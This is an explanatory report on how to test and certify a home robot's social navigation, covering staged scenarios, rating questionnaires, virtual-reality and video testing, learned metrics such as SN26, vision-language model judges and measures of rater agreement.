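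The entries are broad on purpose. Francis and colleagues warn against "solutionizing", or defining a scenario so narrowly that it excludes other natural ways of handling the encounter. For example, if the card said the robot must stop, a robot that moved aside early would fail. They also recommend running a pilot to check that the scenario brings out the behaviour the tester wants to judge.

Some encounters recur in the research, and a tester who uses them can compare the results with earlier ones.

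| Scenario | Encounter | Ideal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal approach | Robot and person meet head-on | Both get past |
| Overtaking | One comes up behind the other | The faster one gets past |
| Intersection | Their paths cross | Both get through without a collision |
| Blind corner | They meet where neither could see the other coming | No collision, and neither blocks the other |
| Narrow doorway | They want to go through in opposite directions | No collision, and neither blocks the other |
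| Entering a room | The robot wants to go in as a person comes out | The robot lets the person out |
| Leaving a room | The robot wants to come out as a person goes in | The robot comes out first |

Other scenarios cover crowds, conversational groups and handovers. The last two rows follow the custom that people leaving a room go first, but in the test by Pirk and others described below, whoever reaches the door first goes first. If a resident got to the laundry room door just before the robot came out, the custom would let the robot go ahead, while the rule in Pirk's test would require it to wait. A certifier would have to choose a rule or let the raters judge.

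### The guidelines

Francis and colleagues give 26 guidelines on studies with people, metrics, scenarios and benchmarks, besides their advice on datasets and simulators.

| Subject | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Studies with people | Follow the rules for research on human subjects, including consent and privacy; keep everyone safe; report enough for others to repeat the study; collect data for a clear purpose |
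| Metrics | Report the standard navigation metrics; screen programs in simulation first; choose settings that suit the context and state them; use learned metrics to improve behaviour; use validated surveys to judge social performance; keep set-ups consistent; analyse and improve experiments in rounds; report several measures and their spread |
| Scenarios | State the research context, the robot's task, the intended human behaviour and the measure of success; cover common scenarios; allow for varied behaviour; check fitness for purpose; use scenario cards |
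| Benchmarks | Evaluate social behaviour; include quantitative metrics; provide programs for comparison; keep the test efficient and repeatable; base judgements of social quality on human data; use validated instruments |

The advice to use validated surveys may be the hardest to follow. None of the nine benchmarks that Francis and colleagues compared had fully validated instruments.

They also advise keeping surveys short, because answers become less reliable as a survey gets longer. The answer options should fit the question, so "How safe was the robot's motion?" should have a scale from "unsafe" to "safe" instead of degrees of agreement. There should also be a "not applicable" option. Asking for ratings too often during an encounter disrupts the behaviour the tester wants to observe.

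For real robots, they suggest at least 30 trials as a rule of thumb. They also recommend comparing the robot with a basic program, such as one that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles. A certifier could also use this program to check the test itself. If raters scored it the same as the robot seeking approval, the ratings would not separate good conduct from bad.

### A test that takes about a minute

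*A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a quick test with five staged scenarios: a head-on meeting, a narrow doorway, a blind corner and two encounters at an intersection. In the first intersection encounter, the person keeps walking and the robot has to stop. In the second, both stop and the person waves the robot on.

Participants get a brief instruction. For the head-on meeting, the researchers point out a path and say, "start walking when the robot is here, the robot is expected to yield". A run takes 15 to 45 seconds. The participant then spends 20 to 40 seconds rating four or five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 0 for "cannot tell" or a run that went wrong. After a head-on meeting, the statements are that the robot:

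- moved to avoid me;
- obstructed my path;
- kept a safe and comfortable distance at all times;
- nearly collided with me;
- made it clear what it wanted to do.

The researchers reverse the scores for negative statements and average the answers. In 20 head-on runs with each program, an ordinary planner averaged 2.2, and a planner trained on 300 recorded demonstrations averaged 4.3. Agreement that the robot obstructed the path fell from 4.3 to 1.7. The test can therefore detect a large difference. But the trained planner had learned from the same scenario, and Pirk and colleagues do not report whether participants knew which program was running.

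Average scores were similar across three participants (2.5 to 2.8) and across three batches of runs with one participant (2.4 to 2.6). The ordinary planner's averages varied more between scenarios, from 1.9 at the doorway to 3.1 at the blind corner in the first of the two places where the researchers staged each scenario. The doorway and blind-corner averages are hard to compare because participants rated different statements in the two scenarios.

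In one blind-corner run, the robot drove onto a participant's foot. The participant's four answers averaged 1.75 out of 5. If nine other runs had averaged 4.3, the average for all ten would still have been just over 4. The questionnaire covers near-collisions but not actual contact. A certifier would need to treat contact as a critical failure.

Some of the statements also favour one way of handling the situation. In the intersection scenario where the robot has to stop, one of the four statements is that it changed course to let the person pass. A robot that stopped perfectly and stayed on its path could get 5 for the other three statements and 1 for that one, an average of only 4.

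*Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation* (2022) describes a similar problem in a pilot that used Pirk's approach. Nine participants, all from the research team, gave 240 sets of ratings. At blind corners, a robot that had learned from human drivers to swing wide averaged almost 3.9 overall but less than 2 on "The robot stopped to let me pass". An ordinary planner averaged no more than 2.4 overall but scored slightly higher than the other robot on that statement because it stopped, although very close to the person. The researchers decided that future questions should not prescribe a solution. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (2023) still used the intersection statements about changing course and stopping.

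The pilot also included three general questions about social norms, comfort and the quality of the robot's motion. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other. Such high consistency supports averaging the answers, but it also suggests that participants hardly distinguished between comfort and social norms.

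Location also mattered. Another program in the pilot scored 4.16 at the blind corner where it had trained but 3.17 at a new one, where it also failed in a fifth of its runs. A certifier who tested a robot only in the manufacturer's hallway could miss a drop like this.

### Standard questionnaires

Pirk's statements concern one encounter, whereas the standard questionnaires mostly record an impression of the robot as a whole.

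| Questionnaire | What raters do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed | Choose a point from 1 to 5 between two opposite words | Likeness to a human, likeness to a living thing, likeability, perceived intelligence, perceived safety |
| Robotic Social Attributes Scale | Say how closely they associate words such as "reliable" or "awkward" with the robot | Warmth, competence, discomfort |
| Perceived Social Intelligence scales | Rate statements about the robot's social skills and manner | Whether it seems to recognise, predict and adapt to people, and whether it seems friendly, helpful, rude or hostile |

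*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) used the first two together and described Godspeed as widely used. The last set is more recent. According to *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018), roboticists worked on it with specialists in psychological measurement because the standard surveys left out some social aspects of navigation.

A robot can get a high Godspeed score and still behave badly. The resident might find the laundry robot likeable and intelligent because it has a pleasant voice and always finds the right bedroom, even though it crowds her in the hallway. The crowding is more likely to affect her ratings of perceived safety, which includes the pairs "anxious/relaxed" and "agitated/calm". If the tester averaged all five parts, high ratings for likeability and intelligence could hide her anxiety. The parts that rate how humanlike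 or alive the robot seems are of little use here, because a considerate robot can still look and move like a machine.

Researchers also reuse the word pairs for other purposes. *Social Navigation for Tour-guide Robot* (2026) uses "machinelike/humanlike" and "fake/natural" as part of its measure of how easy the robot is to follow. A more direct method would be to ask people whether they could follow the robot, or to measure how far behind they fell.

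The discomfort subscale of the Robotic Social Attributes Scale is closer to what a certifier needs, but some people may feel uncomfortable about a robot's appearance before it moves. The tester can separate the effect of behavior from that of appearance by having the same robot behave in different ways and comparing the scores. The Perceived Social Intelligence scales cover rudeness directly, though a robot can seem to understand people without doing so.

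None of the three questionnaires has an established score above which a robot's behavior is acceptable. *Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* (2022) comes closer to such a threshold by adding a question about acceptance to 12 questions from Godspeed. Raters choose a number from 1, "I do not accept the agent's behavior", to 5, "I accept the agent's behavior". It is still unclear whether someone who chooses 3 would want the robot at home.

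### In person, in virtual reality or on a screen

Testers also have to decide how raters will experience the encounter.

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Raters sense the robot's size, sound and closeness, and can react to it | Costly, hard to repeat exactly, and possibly dangerous |
| Virtual reality | Everyone can safely face the same robot | The robot cannot hurt anyone, and raters know it |
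| First-person video | Many people can rate the same recording | Raters cannot affect what happens |
| Top-down animation | Raters concentrate on speed and distance | No sound, height or sense of closeness |

In *ROBOPOL* (2025), participants wore a headset to watch 360-degree recordings of road crossings from a pedestrian's viewpoint, and rated their safety from 0 to 100 after each clip. Trepella and colleagues used top-down animations to focus attention on movement. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* proposed using animations to hide which figure is the robot, so that people's opinions of robots don't affect their ratings.

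*Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) compared virtual reality with the real thing. A large industrial vehicle passed participants on an aggressive, medium or calm path, and they pressed a trigger to show that they felt threatened. These are the average total times for which they pressed it:

| Path | Virtual reality | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 6.4 s | 3.8 s |
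| Medium | 1.8 s | 1.1 s |
| Calm | 2.4 s | 0.9 s |

The aggressive path did worst in both settings, with 90 per cent of participants using the trigger in virtual reality and 75 per cent with the real vehicle. But people pressed longer in virtual reality on every path, and the calm path did worse than the medium one in virtual reality. That reversal may be chance, because the sample was small and people varied widely. The longer presses are a bigger problem for a certifier, because a four-second limit on pressing would have failed the aggressive path in virtual reality but passed it with the real vehicle.

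*Point of View* (2026) suggests that a real robot might provoke stronger responses than a virtual one, because people hear it, share a space with it and may feel at risk. A tester therefore could not safely correct virtual-reality results by assuming that they are always exaggerated.

*Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022) reports a study with 24 people in which participants rated a real robot's navigation 4.5 out of 5 for comfort. The researchers describe the experience as similar to virtual reality. However, the robot followed preferences that the participants had demonstrated themselves, so the similarity does not establish that people would detect poor navigation in virtual reality.

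Video can give similar results to live trials. In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, Woods, Walters and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between the two when a robot fetched an object, but warned against replacing live trials with video. In *Methodological Issues in HRI*, Woods, Dautenhahn and colleagues found high agreement about how a robot should approach. With both methods, participants strongly disliked a direct frontal approach, especially when they were seated.

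These findings concern preferences that people can form from a distance. Pirk and colleagues note that an onlooker would hardly have noticed the robot touching the participant's foot. Video studies also cannot show how viewers would react in person. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) repeated an online video study in person, which let the researchers film whether people complied with the robot. A hidden operator steered the robot to match the video. This made the comparison between the video and in-person studies fair, but a certifier would have to test the robot driving itself.

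Virtual reality and video are therefore useful for finding bad behaviour early, but the final judgement should come from people who have encountered the physical robot.

### Telling people how to walk

People may not behave naturally even when they meet the robot in person. Participants in Pirk's test know where to walk, when to start and what the robot should do. Someone who would normally step aside may keep going because of the instructions, so the tester never learns that the robot makes people move out of its way. Telling participants that the robot should yield also hints at the right answers to the questionnaire.

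Supporters of scripts reply that unscripted encounters cannot be compared. A robot in one home might meet a resident strolling to the kitchen, while a robot in another meets someone rushing out with a suitcase. If the first robot gets better ratings, the tester cannot tell whether it behaved better or had an easier encounter. Francis and colleagues accept that individual encounters in public places are not reproducible. A very large study can collect enough similar encounters to compare, but such studies are the most expensive and potentially the most dangerous.

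I think the objection justifies changing the instructions, but not abandoning staged scenarios. A tester can give each participant the same errand and starting point without specifying the path or mentioning what the robot should do. Francis and colleagues also describe looser arrangements, such as a "Robot Happy Hour", where people socialise while robots move around them.

The reply is also too strong, because a tester can use the criteria on a scenario card to find head-on meetings in home recordings. If people step aside far more often at home than in the staged version, the staging has probably changed their behaviour. Home trials can also reveal problems that nobody thought to stage, which the tester can turn into new scenarios.

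### A protocol sheet for the laundry robot

The sheet below applies these lessons to the hallway. Its numbers are examples, and no standard requires them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | A hallway 1.2 metres wide and 6 metres long, with an open doorway halfway along |
| Robot | The model on sale, 0.5 metres wide, carrying a full basket and driving itself |
| Robot's task | Take the basket to the bedroom at the far end within two minutes |
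| Participants | 30 people of different ages from outside the company, including some who use walking aids |
| Instruction | "Please fetch the book from the table at the other end" |
| Variations | Hands free, carrying a tray, and talking on the phone, in an order that varies between participants |
| Success | The basket arrives on time and the participant can reach the book |
| Critical failures | The robot touches the participant, causes a fall or traps someone in the hallway |
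| Recordings | The gap between their bodies, both speeds, anything the robot says, and whether the participant stops, backs up or presses against the wall |
| Questions after each run | How comfortable did you feel? How easy was it to tell what the robot would do? How considerate was it? Would you accept this behaviour at home? |
| Comparison | The same runs with a basic program that drives down the middle and stops only for obstacles |
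| Safeguards | Informed consent, and a monitor with a stop button |

The doorway gives the robot somewhere to wait, because passing would leave a gap of at most 20 centimetres. The questions do not favour waiting over moving aside. Each question should have its own set of answers, including "not applicable", and participants should not know which program the robot is running.

With three variations each, 30 participants would complete 90 runs per program. At the speed of Pirk's test, the runs and answers would take about 50 minutes to just over two hours, plus time to brief people and return the robot to its starting point.

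## Whether computed scores match human judgement

The hallway test on the protocol sheet needs 30 people for each program, but software can compute distances and intrusions from a recording in seconds. If those numbers closely matched what people say about the robot, a manufacturer could check every software update without recruiting anyone, and a certifier could use human raters only for the final decision.

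### Eleven metrics and 70 respondents

Trepella and colleagues tested whether computed scores match human judgement, using a small wheeled robot in a 4 by 5 metre laboratory space. They staged eight scenarios: a head-on pass, an overtaking, three crossings with two or three walkers, a blind U-shaped turn, a mixed scene, and a curious person following the robot and getting in its way. The robot went through each scenario three times with different settings, for a total of 24 runs. Its speed never exceeded 0.6 metres per second.

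The researchers computed eleven metrics for each run. Four describe ordinary navigation: time to the goal, path length, average speed and total change of heading. The other seven concern people: the average distance to the nearest person, the share of time spent in each of Hall's four zones, and social work, in total and per second.

Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched animations of the runs and rated four qualities from 1 to 5:

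- unobtrusiveness, or whether the robot moves around without people noticing it;
- friendliness, or how little its path disturbs people;
- smoothness;
- avoidance foresight, or whether it adjusts its path early enough to prevent a collision.

In every scenario, the ratings differed significantly between the three runs, so respondents could tell the robot's settings apart. Random answers therefore cannot explain a poor match between the ratings and the metrics.

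The researchers compared the two kinds of score using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. They split the 24 runs into two groups twice, once by their ratings and once by their metrics, then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how similar the two splits were.

The index works on pairs. Twenty-four runs make 276 pairs, and two divisions agree on a pair if both put the runs together or both keep them apart. Even random divisions agree on many pairs, so the index corrects for luck:

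Adjusted Rand index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

The index is 1 when two divisions are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With all eleven metrics, it was −0.04, so the metrics reproduced the human grouping no better than a random division would.

The scaling may have contributed to this, because it makes each metric relative to the three runs of a scenario, whereas raters can judge all three to be poor. K-means also gives every metric equal weight, so a few uninformative metrics can obscure the rest.

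### The best of 2,047 subsets

Trepella and colleagues tried all 2,047 possible subsets of eleven metrics. The best subset, which scored 0.54, contained average speed, social work per second, time in intimate space, time in personal space, and average distance to the nearest person. The next two subsets each scored 0.42.

An index of 0.54 would be a good result if it came from a single test. If the ratings divide 24 runs into 12 good and 12 poor, and the metrics agree except for putting three of the poor runs in the good group, the index is 0.54. A subset with this score might therefore misplace about three runs in 24.

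But the researchers chose this subset because it scored highest on the same 24 runs, and the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. In the example, the metrics divide the runs into groups of 15 and 9. A random division into groups of those sizes would match the ratings with a score of 0.54 or more about once in 3,000 tries, so there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of 2,047 independent random divisions would do so.

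That calculation overstates the problem because the real subsets share metrics. Many of them produce similar groupings, so there were fewer than 2,047 independent chances to score well by luck. Still, the same five metrics would probably score lower than 0.54 on new runs. The usual safeguard is to choose the subset on some runs and test it on others, but 24 runs are too few for that.

The evidence for individual metrics is somewhat better. When the researchers summed the index over all the subsets containing each metric, time in intimate space and average distance to the nearest person ranked near the top. A total over many subsets depends less on one lucky combination, though it still comes from the same runs. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and propose the metrics as a complement to surveys, useful for early screening.

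### A metric learned from ratings

Another approach is to train a model to predict ratings. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues describe one such learned metric, SN26, in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. They started with the 4,427 mostly simulated trajectories mentioned earlier. The 182 real ones came from a university laboratory and an older dataset. They increased the total to 7,472 by removing some or all of the walls.

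Raters watched overhead videos of the trajectories, each with a written context such as a robot carrying fragile objects through a hospital. They scored the robot's behaviour on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"). Every survey included the same 15 control questions and repeated five of them to check whether each rater answered consistently.

Of the 49 people who took part, 34 completed the control questions. The researchers excluded 12 of these, eight for answering the repeated questions too inconsistently and six for differing too much from the group's average, so two presumably failed both checks. The remaining 22 people's scores covered 4,402 trajectories.

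SN26 is a recurrent neural network, which processes a recording one moment at a time and keeps a running summary. Its inputs include the robot's position, speed and acceleration, and computed metrics such as collisions, intrusions and distance to the nearest person. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, converts the written context into numbers, such as estimates of how urgent the task is and how far the robot should stay from people. After the last moment, the network gives the whole trajectory a score from 0 to 1.

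SN26 missed the rater's score by an average of 0.16 on 211 trajectories not used in training, equivalent to about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. Part of the error comes from differences in taste between raters, which no model could predict from the trajectory alone. On the control questions, where many people had scored the same video, SN26 missed the average score by only 0.053. However, the researchers had selected raters partly for agreeing on those videos, so this figure probably understates the error.

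Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues also compared SN26 with common metrics. In the table, the ordinary correlation shows how closely a metric and the human scores follow a straight line. The rank correlation shows only how closely their orderings of the trajectories match. Both range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means people tended to give lower scores when the metric was higher.

| Metric | Correlation | Rank correlation |
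|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Intrusions within 0.4 m | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Intrusions within 0.8 m | −0.184 | −0.252 |
| Time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Total change of heading | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Minimum distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |

In a straight-line fit, SN26 accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in raters' scores, and collisions with people account for about 15 per cent (the squares of their correlations). Intrusions within 0.4 metres matched the scores better than intrusions within 0.8 metres, so raters seem to have minded very close passes more than moderately close ones.

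The comparison favours SN26, because it combines many of these metrics and was trained on ratings from the same 22 people, whereas each of the other metrics was tested on its own. It would be fairer to compare SN26 with a simple weighted sum of the same metrics, fitted to the same ratings. If the sum predicted the ratings nearly as well, a certifier might prefer it, because a manufacturer could see exactly why its robot had lost points.

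### Why minimum distance has two such different correlations

The ordinary correlation between minimum distance and the human scores is almost zero (0.009), but the rank correlation is moderate (0.397). A few unusual trajectories can cause a difference like this, as five invented runs show.

| Minimum distance | Human score |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 |
| 1 m | 0.6 |
| 2 m | 0.8 |
| 10 m | 0.4 |

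In the first four runs, people give higher scores as the robot stays further away. In the last run, at 10 metres, the robot is far from everyone but gets a mediocre score, perhaps because it hit a table. The ordinary correlation for the five runs is 0.08, because the last distance is so much longer than the others that this run largely determines the slope of the fitted line. The rank correlation is 0.70, because ranking treats 10 metres only as the longest distance.

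If comfort levels off with distance, as it did for Jafari and colleagues, a straight line fits the relationship badly. Recordings of empty rooms could also affect the correlation. One of SN26's inputs marks whether anyone is present, which suggests that it includes some of these recordings. If the software enters a very large distance for them, they would distort the ordinary correlation much more than the rank correlation.

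A certifier should therefore not conclude from the 0.009 that distance is irrelevant, or from the 0.397 that more distance is always better. Once a robot is two metres away, another metre may make no difference to the person and only lengthen the route.

### The limits of SN26

The dataset covers only tasks in which the robot goes from one place to another. It has no examples of a robot following someone, guiding them or handing them anything. The rooms measure 6 to 10 metres a side and are furnished only with chairs, shelves, tables, lights and plants. SN26 would still produce a score for a resident's 1.2-metre hallway, which is well outside that range, but a certifier would have no evidence that the score was right.

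Raters saw only top-down videos, so the drawbacks of that method apply here. The same 22 people provided the scores for both training and testing. The correlation of 0.797 therefore shows that SN26 can predict how those people would score a new trajectory, which is easier than predicting how a new group would score it.

The context scores are another weak point. To test how much each kind of information mattered to SN26, the researchers removed groups of inputs one at a time. Removing the collision inputs raised the average error from 0.160 to 0.190, and removing the intrusion inputs raised it to 0.191. Removing any one of the three groups of context inputs raised it to at most 0.165. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that inconsistent estimates from the language model may explain why urgency contributed so little. Raters may also have paid more attention to the video than to the text,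 or the remaining context inputs may have made up for the missing ones.

SN26 responds to context in some cases. The researchers generated 101 simulated trajectories past one or more people and had SN26 score them in four contexts. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire, SN26 scored its slowest speed near zero and penalized close passes less. When the robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus, SN26 penalized high speed more. These differences are sensible, but the researchers judged them by their own expectations and did not collect ratings of the new trajectories.

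Someone who scores the same video 0.2 and then 0.8 adds little information, so it makes sense to remove inconsistent raters. It is harder to defend removing people because they disagree with the average, since some might have been careless but others might consistently dislike robots that come within a metre. Removing them makes the remaining scores more uniform and easier to predict, so SN26 looks more accurate, but it becomes a worse guide to how a robot would affect people who are unusually sensitive to closeness, whom a certifier may particularly want to protect.

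The researchers could have kept every rater who was consistent and trained the model to predict the spread of scores as well as the average. A trajectory that nearly everyone scores 0.6 differs from one that most people score 0.8 and a few score 0.1, even if the averages are similar.

### Onlookers and the person in the encounter

SN26 and the survey by Trepella and colleagues both rely on people who watched a robot on a screen. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well onlookers can judge what someone in the encounter thinks of the robot.

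Sixty people wearing virtual-reality headsets followed a robot guide through a crowded warehouse. The robot usually drove sensibly but sometimes spun on the spot or set off in the wrong direction. The simulation paused around each change so that participants could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. These pauses disrupted the journey less than interviews in a real warehouse would have.

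The researchers then chose 120 eight-second excerpts and asked 100 other people to predict the participants' ratings, with a small bonus for each correct answer. These annotators saw a moving map, a reconstruction of the participant's face, or both. They predicted the exact competence rating 40 per cent of the time with the map, 19 per cent with the face, and 42 per cent with both. Random guessing would be correct about 20 per cent of the time.

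Even with both views, annotators missed the competence rating by about one point on average. A film of the scene might have helped, since the maps were fairly abstract. But the result suggests that a metric trained on onlookers' ratings could predict those ratings perfectly and still not match the judgement of the person beside the robot.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict the participants' own ratings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, predicted the exact competence rating from the map and face data 52 per cent of the time, ten percentage points better than the annotators. It outperformed them mainly when the robot behaved much the same way throughout an excerpt. The annotators did better when the robot switched behaviour or when people interfered with its journey, probably because they could use common sense about unusual events.

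A certifier would need predictions for people who weren't in the training data, so the researchers repeated the training with one participant left out each time. They used the F1 score, which combines how often a predicted category is correct with how many of the real cases are found, and has a maximum of 1. The average score across the three qualities was 0.25 for exact ratings and 0.62 when the models only had to separate poor ratings from the rest. Some of that improvement is due to guessing between two options being easier than guessing among five.

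The researchers then tried the method on a real robot in two indoor spaces at Yale University, where 45 passers-by agreed to follow it. A model trained on data from the real robot scored between 0.58 and 0.61 at separating poor ratings from the rest, depending on the quality being rated, while a model trained only on virtual-reality data scored between 0.55 and 0.58. Results varied widely from person to person, partly because each follower gave only about five sets of ratings.

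Spinning and going the wrong way are obvious faults, but passing a little too close would be harder to detect, and participants did not rate comfort. Their three ratings were also so strongly correlated that a single factor explained 77 per cent of the variation. The models may therefore have learned to recognize poor performance in general, without distinguishing much between confusing behaviour and incompetence.

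*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) reports that modelling cause and effect improves predictions of how people perceive a robot's competence and intention. A causal model is also easier to inspect, which would help a manufacturer contest a score.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret both images and text, could in principle account for things that position data leaves out, such as a closed bedroom door or a resident holding a phone. It can also score a robot's behaviour without being trained on ratings of robots, but its scores are useful to a certifier only if they agree with human judgement.

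*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these models understand what is happening around a robot. It has 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 short scenes of a robot moving among pedestrians on a university campus. The questions cover where people are, how they move, and whether and how they are interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each scene.

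The benchmark scores an answer by the share of people who chose it. If three out of five people think the robot is yielding, a model that gives the same answer scores 0.6. That is the highest possible score on that question, so the highest possible average across all questions is well below 1.

| Source of the answers | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
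| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The best model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But simple rules based on pedestrians' positions did slightly better, which is a reason to doubt that the models added much in these scenes. Rules have an advantage when a question is about movement that someone has already measured, but they would be less useful for deciding whether a closed door means the robot should keep out.

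These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better judges. *NavGPT-3* (2026) checked two models that graded a navigating robot's answers to questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with the human grade on 46 of 50 answers, while the older GPT-4o-mini agreed on 36. However, judging whether an answer is correct is different from judging whether a robot was considerate.

Other tests from 2026 come closer to social conduct. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) compared a vision-language model's choices of path with those of 54 people. Experts drew three or four possible paths on each image, and the participants chose the one they would take while respecting social norms. The model chose 12 times for each image, and in most cases its two most frequent choices included the path people chose most often. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random picks out of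 three or four would include that path between half and two-thirds of the time.

*G2-Nav* (2026) used a vision-language model to score possible paths for a robot. Over 83 trials, the resulting paths were an average of 0.55 metres from the paths people preferred, compared with 1.12 metres without the scoring. The scoring evidently helped, but in a hallway 1.2 metres wide, an error of 0.55 metres could put the robot in the middle instead of against the wall.

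General-purpose models may also need examples of what people want. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a fairly small set of human annotations, and it produced socially compliant behaviour more reliably than GPT-4o and Claude did without such training. For a certifier, this suggests adjusting a judge model with local ratings before using it, then checking it against ratings not used to adjust it.

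A model may rank robots in the same order as people do but still score them too generously. *Social Caption* (2026) had vision-language models and people score written descriptions of social interactions in videos. Most of the models gave higher scores than people did, and they showed a mild preference for their own descriptions. The researchers recommend using the scores mainly for comparison. A model that scores too generously could still help a manufacturer choose between two programs, but it might approve a robot that residents would reject.

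None of these 2026 results compares a model's ratings of a robot's conduct with ratings by people who met the robot. A direct test would give the model recordings from the staged hallway, ask it the questions the participants answered, and compare the answers separately for comfort, legibility and consideration. The tester should report both the correlation and the average difference in scores, because a model's scores can correlate well with the participants' and still be consistently too high.

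### Which qualities the scores capture

Computed metrics capture closeness better than any other quality. When Trepella and colleagues compared each metric with each rating, distance to the nearest person and time in Hall's zones were linked to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and avoidance foresight. Average speed was linked to foresight but not to friendliness. Eleven metrics and four ratings gave 44 comparisons, of which about two could be expected to look significant by chance. The links with distance are more credible than an isolated result because they recur across several ratings and fit the intrusion results for SN26.

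Computed scores match human judgements of smoothness poorly. Trepella and colleagues expected the total change of heading to reflect smoothness, but only time to the goal had a sufficiently strong link to it. This is probably because a robot can move jerkily without turning. If the laundry robot repeatedly braked and sped up while driving straight down the hallway, its total change of heading would be zero, so it would score better than a robot that made one wide, smooth curve around the resident.

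The failure may therefore come from the choice of metrics rather than from any deep difficulty in measuring smoothness. None of the eleven metrics captures changes in speed. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) uses average acceleration for this purpose, and SocNavBench computes jerkiness. Researchers could compute both for the existing 24 runs and check whether they match the smoothness ratings, without recruiting anyone new. SN26 already takes acceleration into account, but its raters gave only one overall score, so it cannot show whether a robot lost points for jerky movement or for crowding someone.

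Computed scores partly match human judgements of how clear a robot's intentions are. The models built by Zhang and colleagues could often tell when a follower found the robot's intentions unclear, but the robot's faults were extreme. For politeness in speech, there are almost no computed scores to compare with human judgement, because the eleven metrics and SN26 don't account for sound.

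## Whether ratings are repeatable

Researchers check computed scores against human ratings, but those ratings can also change when the test is repeated. If the laundry robot averages 4 out of 5 for consideration in the staged hallway, a certifier needs to know how much of that score depends on the rater, the run and the building. A tester needs a different method to measure each of these effects.

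| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Does one rater repeat the same score? | Show people the same recording twice, mixed in with others |
| Do raters agree? | Show the same recording to many people |
| Does the robot behave alike on each run? | Record several runs and have the same people rate them all |
| Would another test site get the same result? | Send the same robot and protocol to a second laboratory |

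### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two people each pass 90 of 100 recordings and fail the other ten. If each had picked their ten failures at random, they would have agreed on about 82 recordings. Agreement on 88 is therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses this as (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance in the same way.

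Weighted kappa suits rating scales because it counts close scores as partial agreement. On a five-point scale, the linear version counts scores of 4 and 5 as three-quarters of an agreement, while the quadratic version counts them as fifteen-sixteenths. The same ratings can therefore produce different kappas, so a standard would have to specify the version as well as a sensible minimum. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* used the quadratic version to screen SN26's raters and required a kappa of only 0.1 between each person's repeated ratings.

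*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports linear kappas for four people who rated a robot's navigation. Each scored 200 samples twice, and every pair of raters had at least 609 samples in common. On the first of two questions, each rater's agreement with their own earlier scores was "almost perfect", which usually means a kappa above 0.8. Agreement between raters was lower, mostly in the range researchers call substantial. Both were generally lower on the second question, perhaps because people disagree about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently.

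The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things people are rating:

ICC = variation between scenes ÷ (variation between scenes + variation between ratings of the same scene)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, this version of the ICC falls when one rater is consistently harsher. If one person gives three scenes 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is only 0.6. Both raters rank the scenes identically, but with a pass mark of 3, the second rater would fail a scene that the first passes.

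Researchers disagree about what counts as a good ICC. *Naturalistic assessments across the lifespan*, a review of psychological tests, classes anything below 0.5 as low. *EMOTICOM*, which presents a set of such tests, calls 0.41 to 0.59 fair and advises caution with the labels. A manufacturer could describe an ICC of 0.45 as either low or fair, so the number is more informative than the label.

### How many raters are enough

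Averaging several people's ratings makes the result more reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater and n is the number of raters, then

Reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

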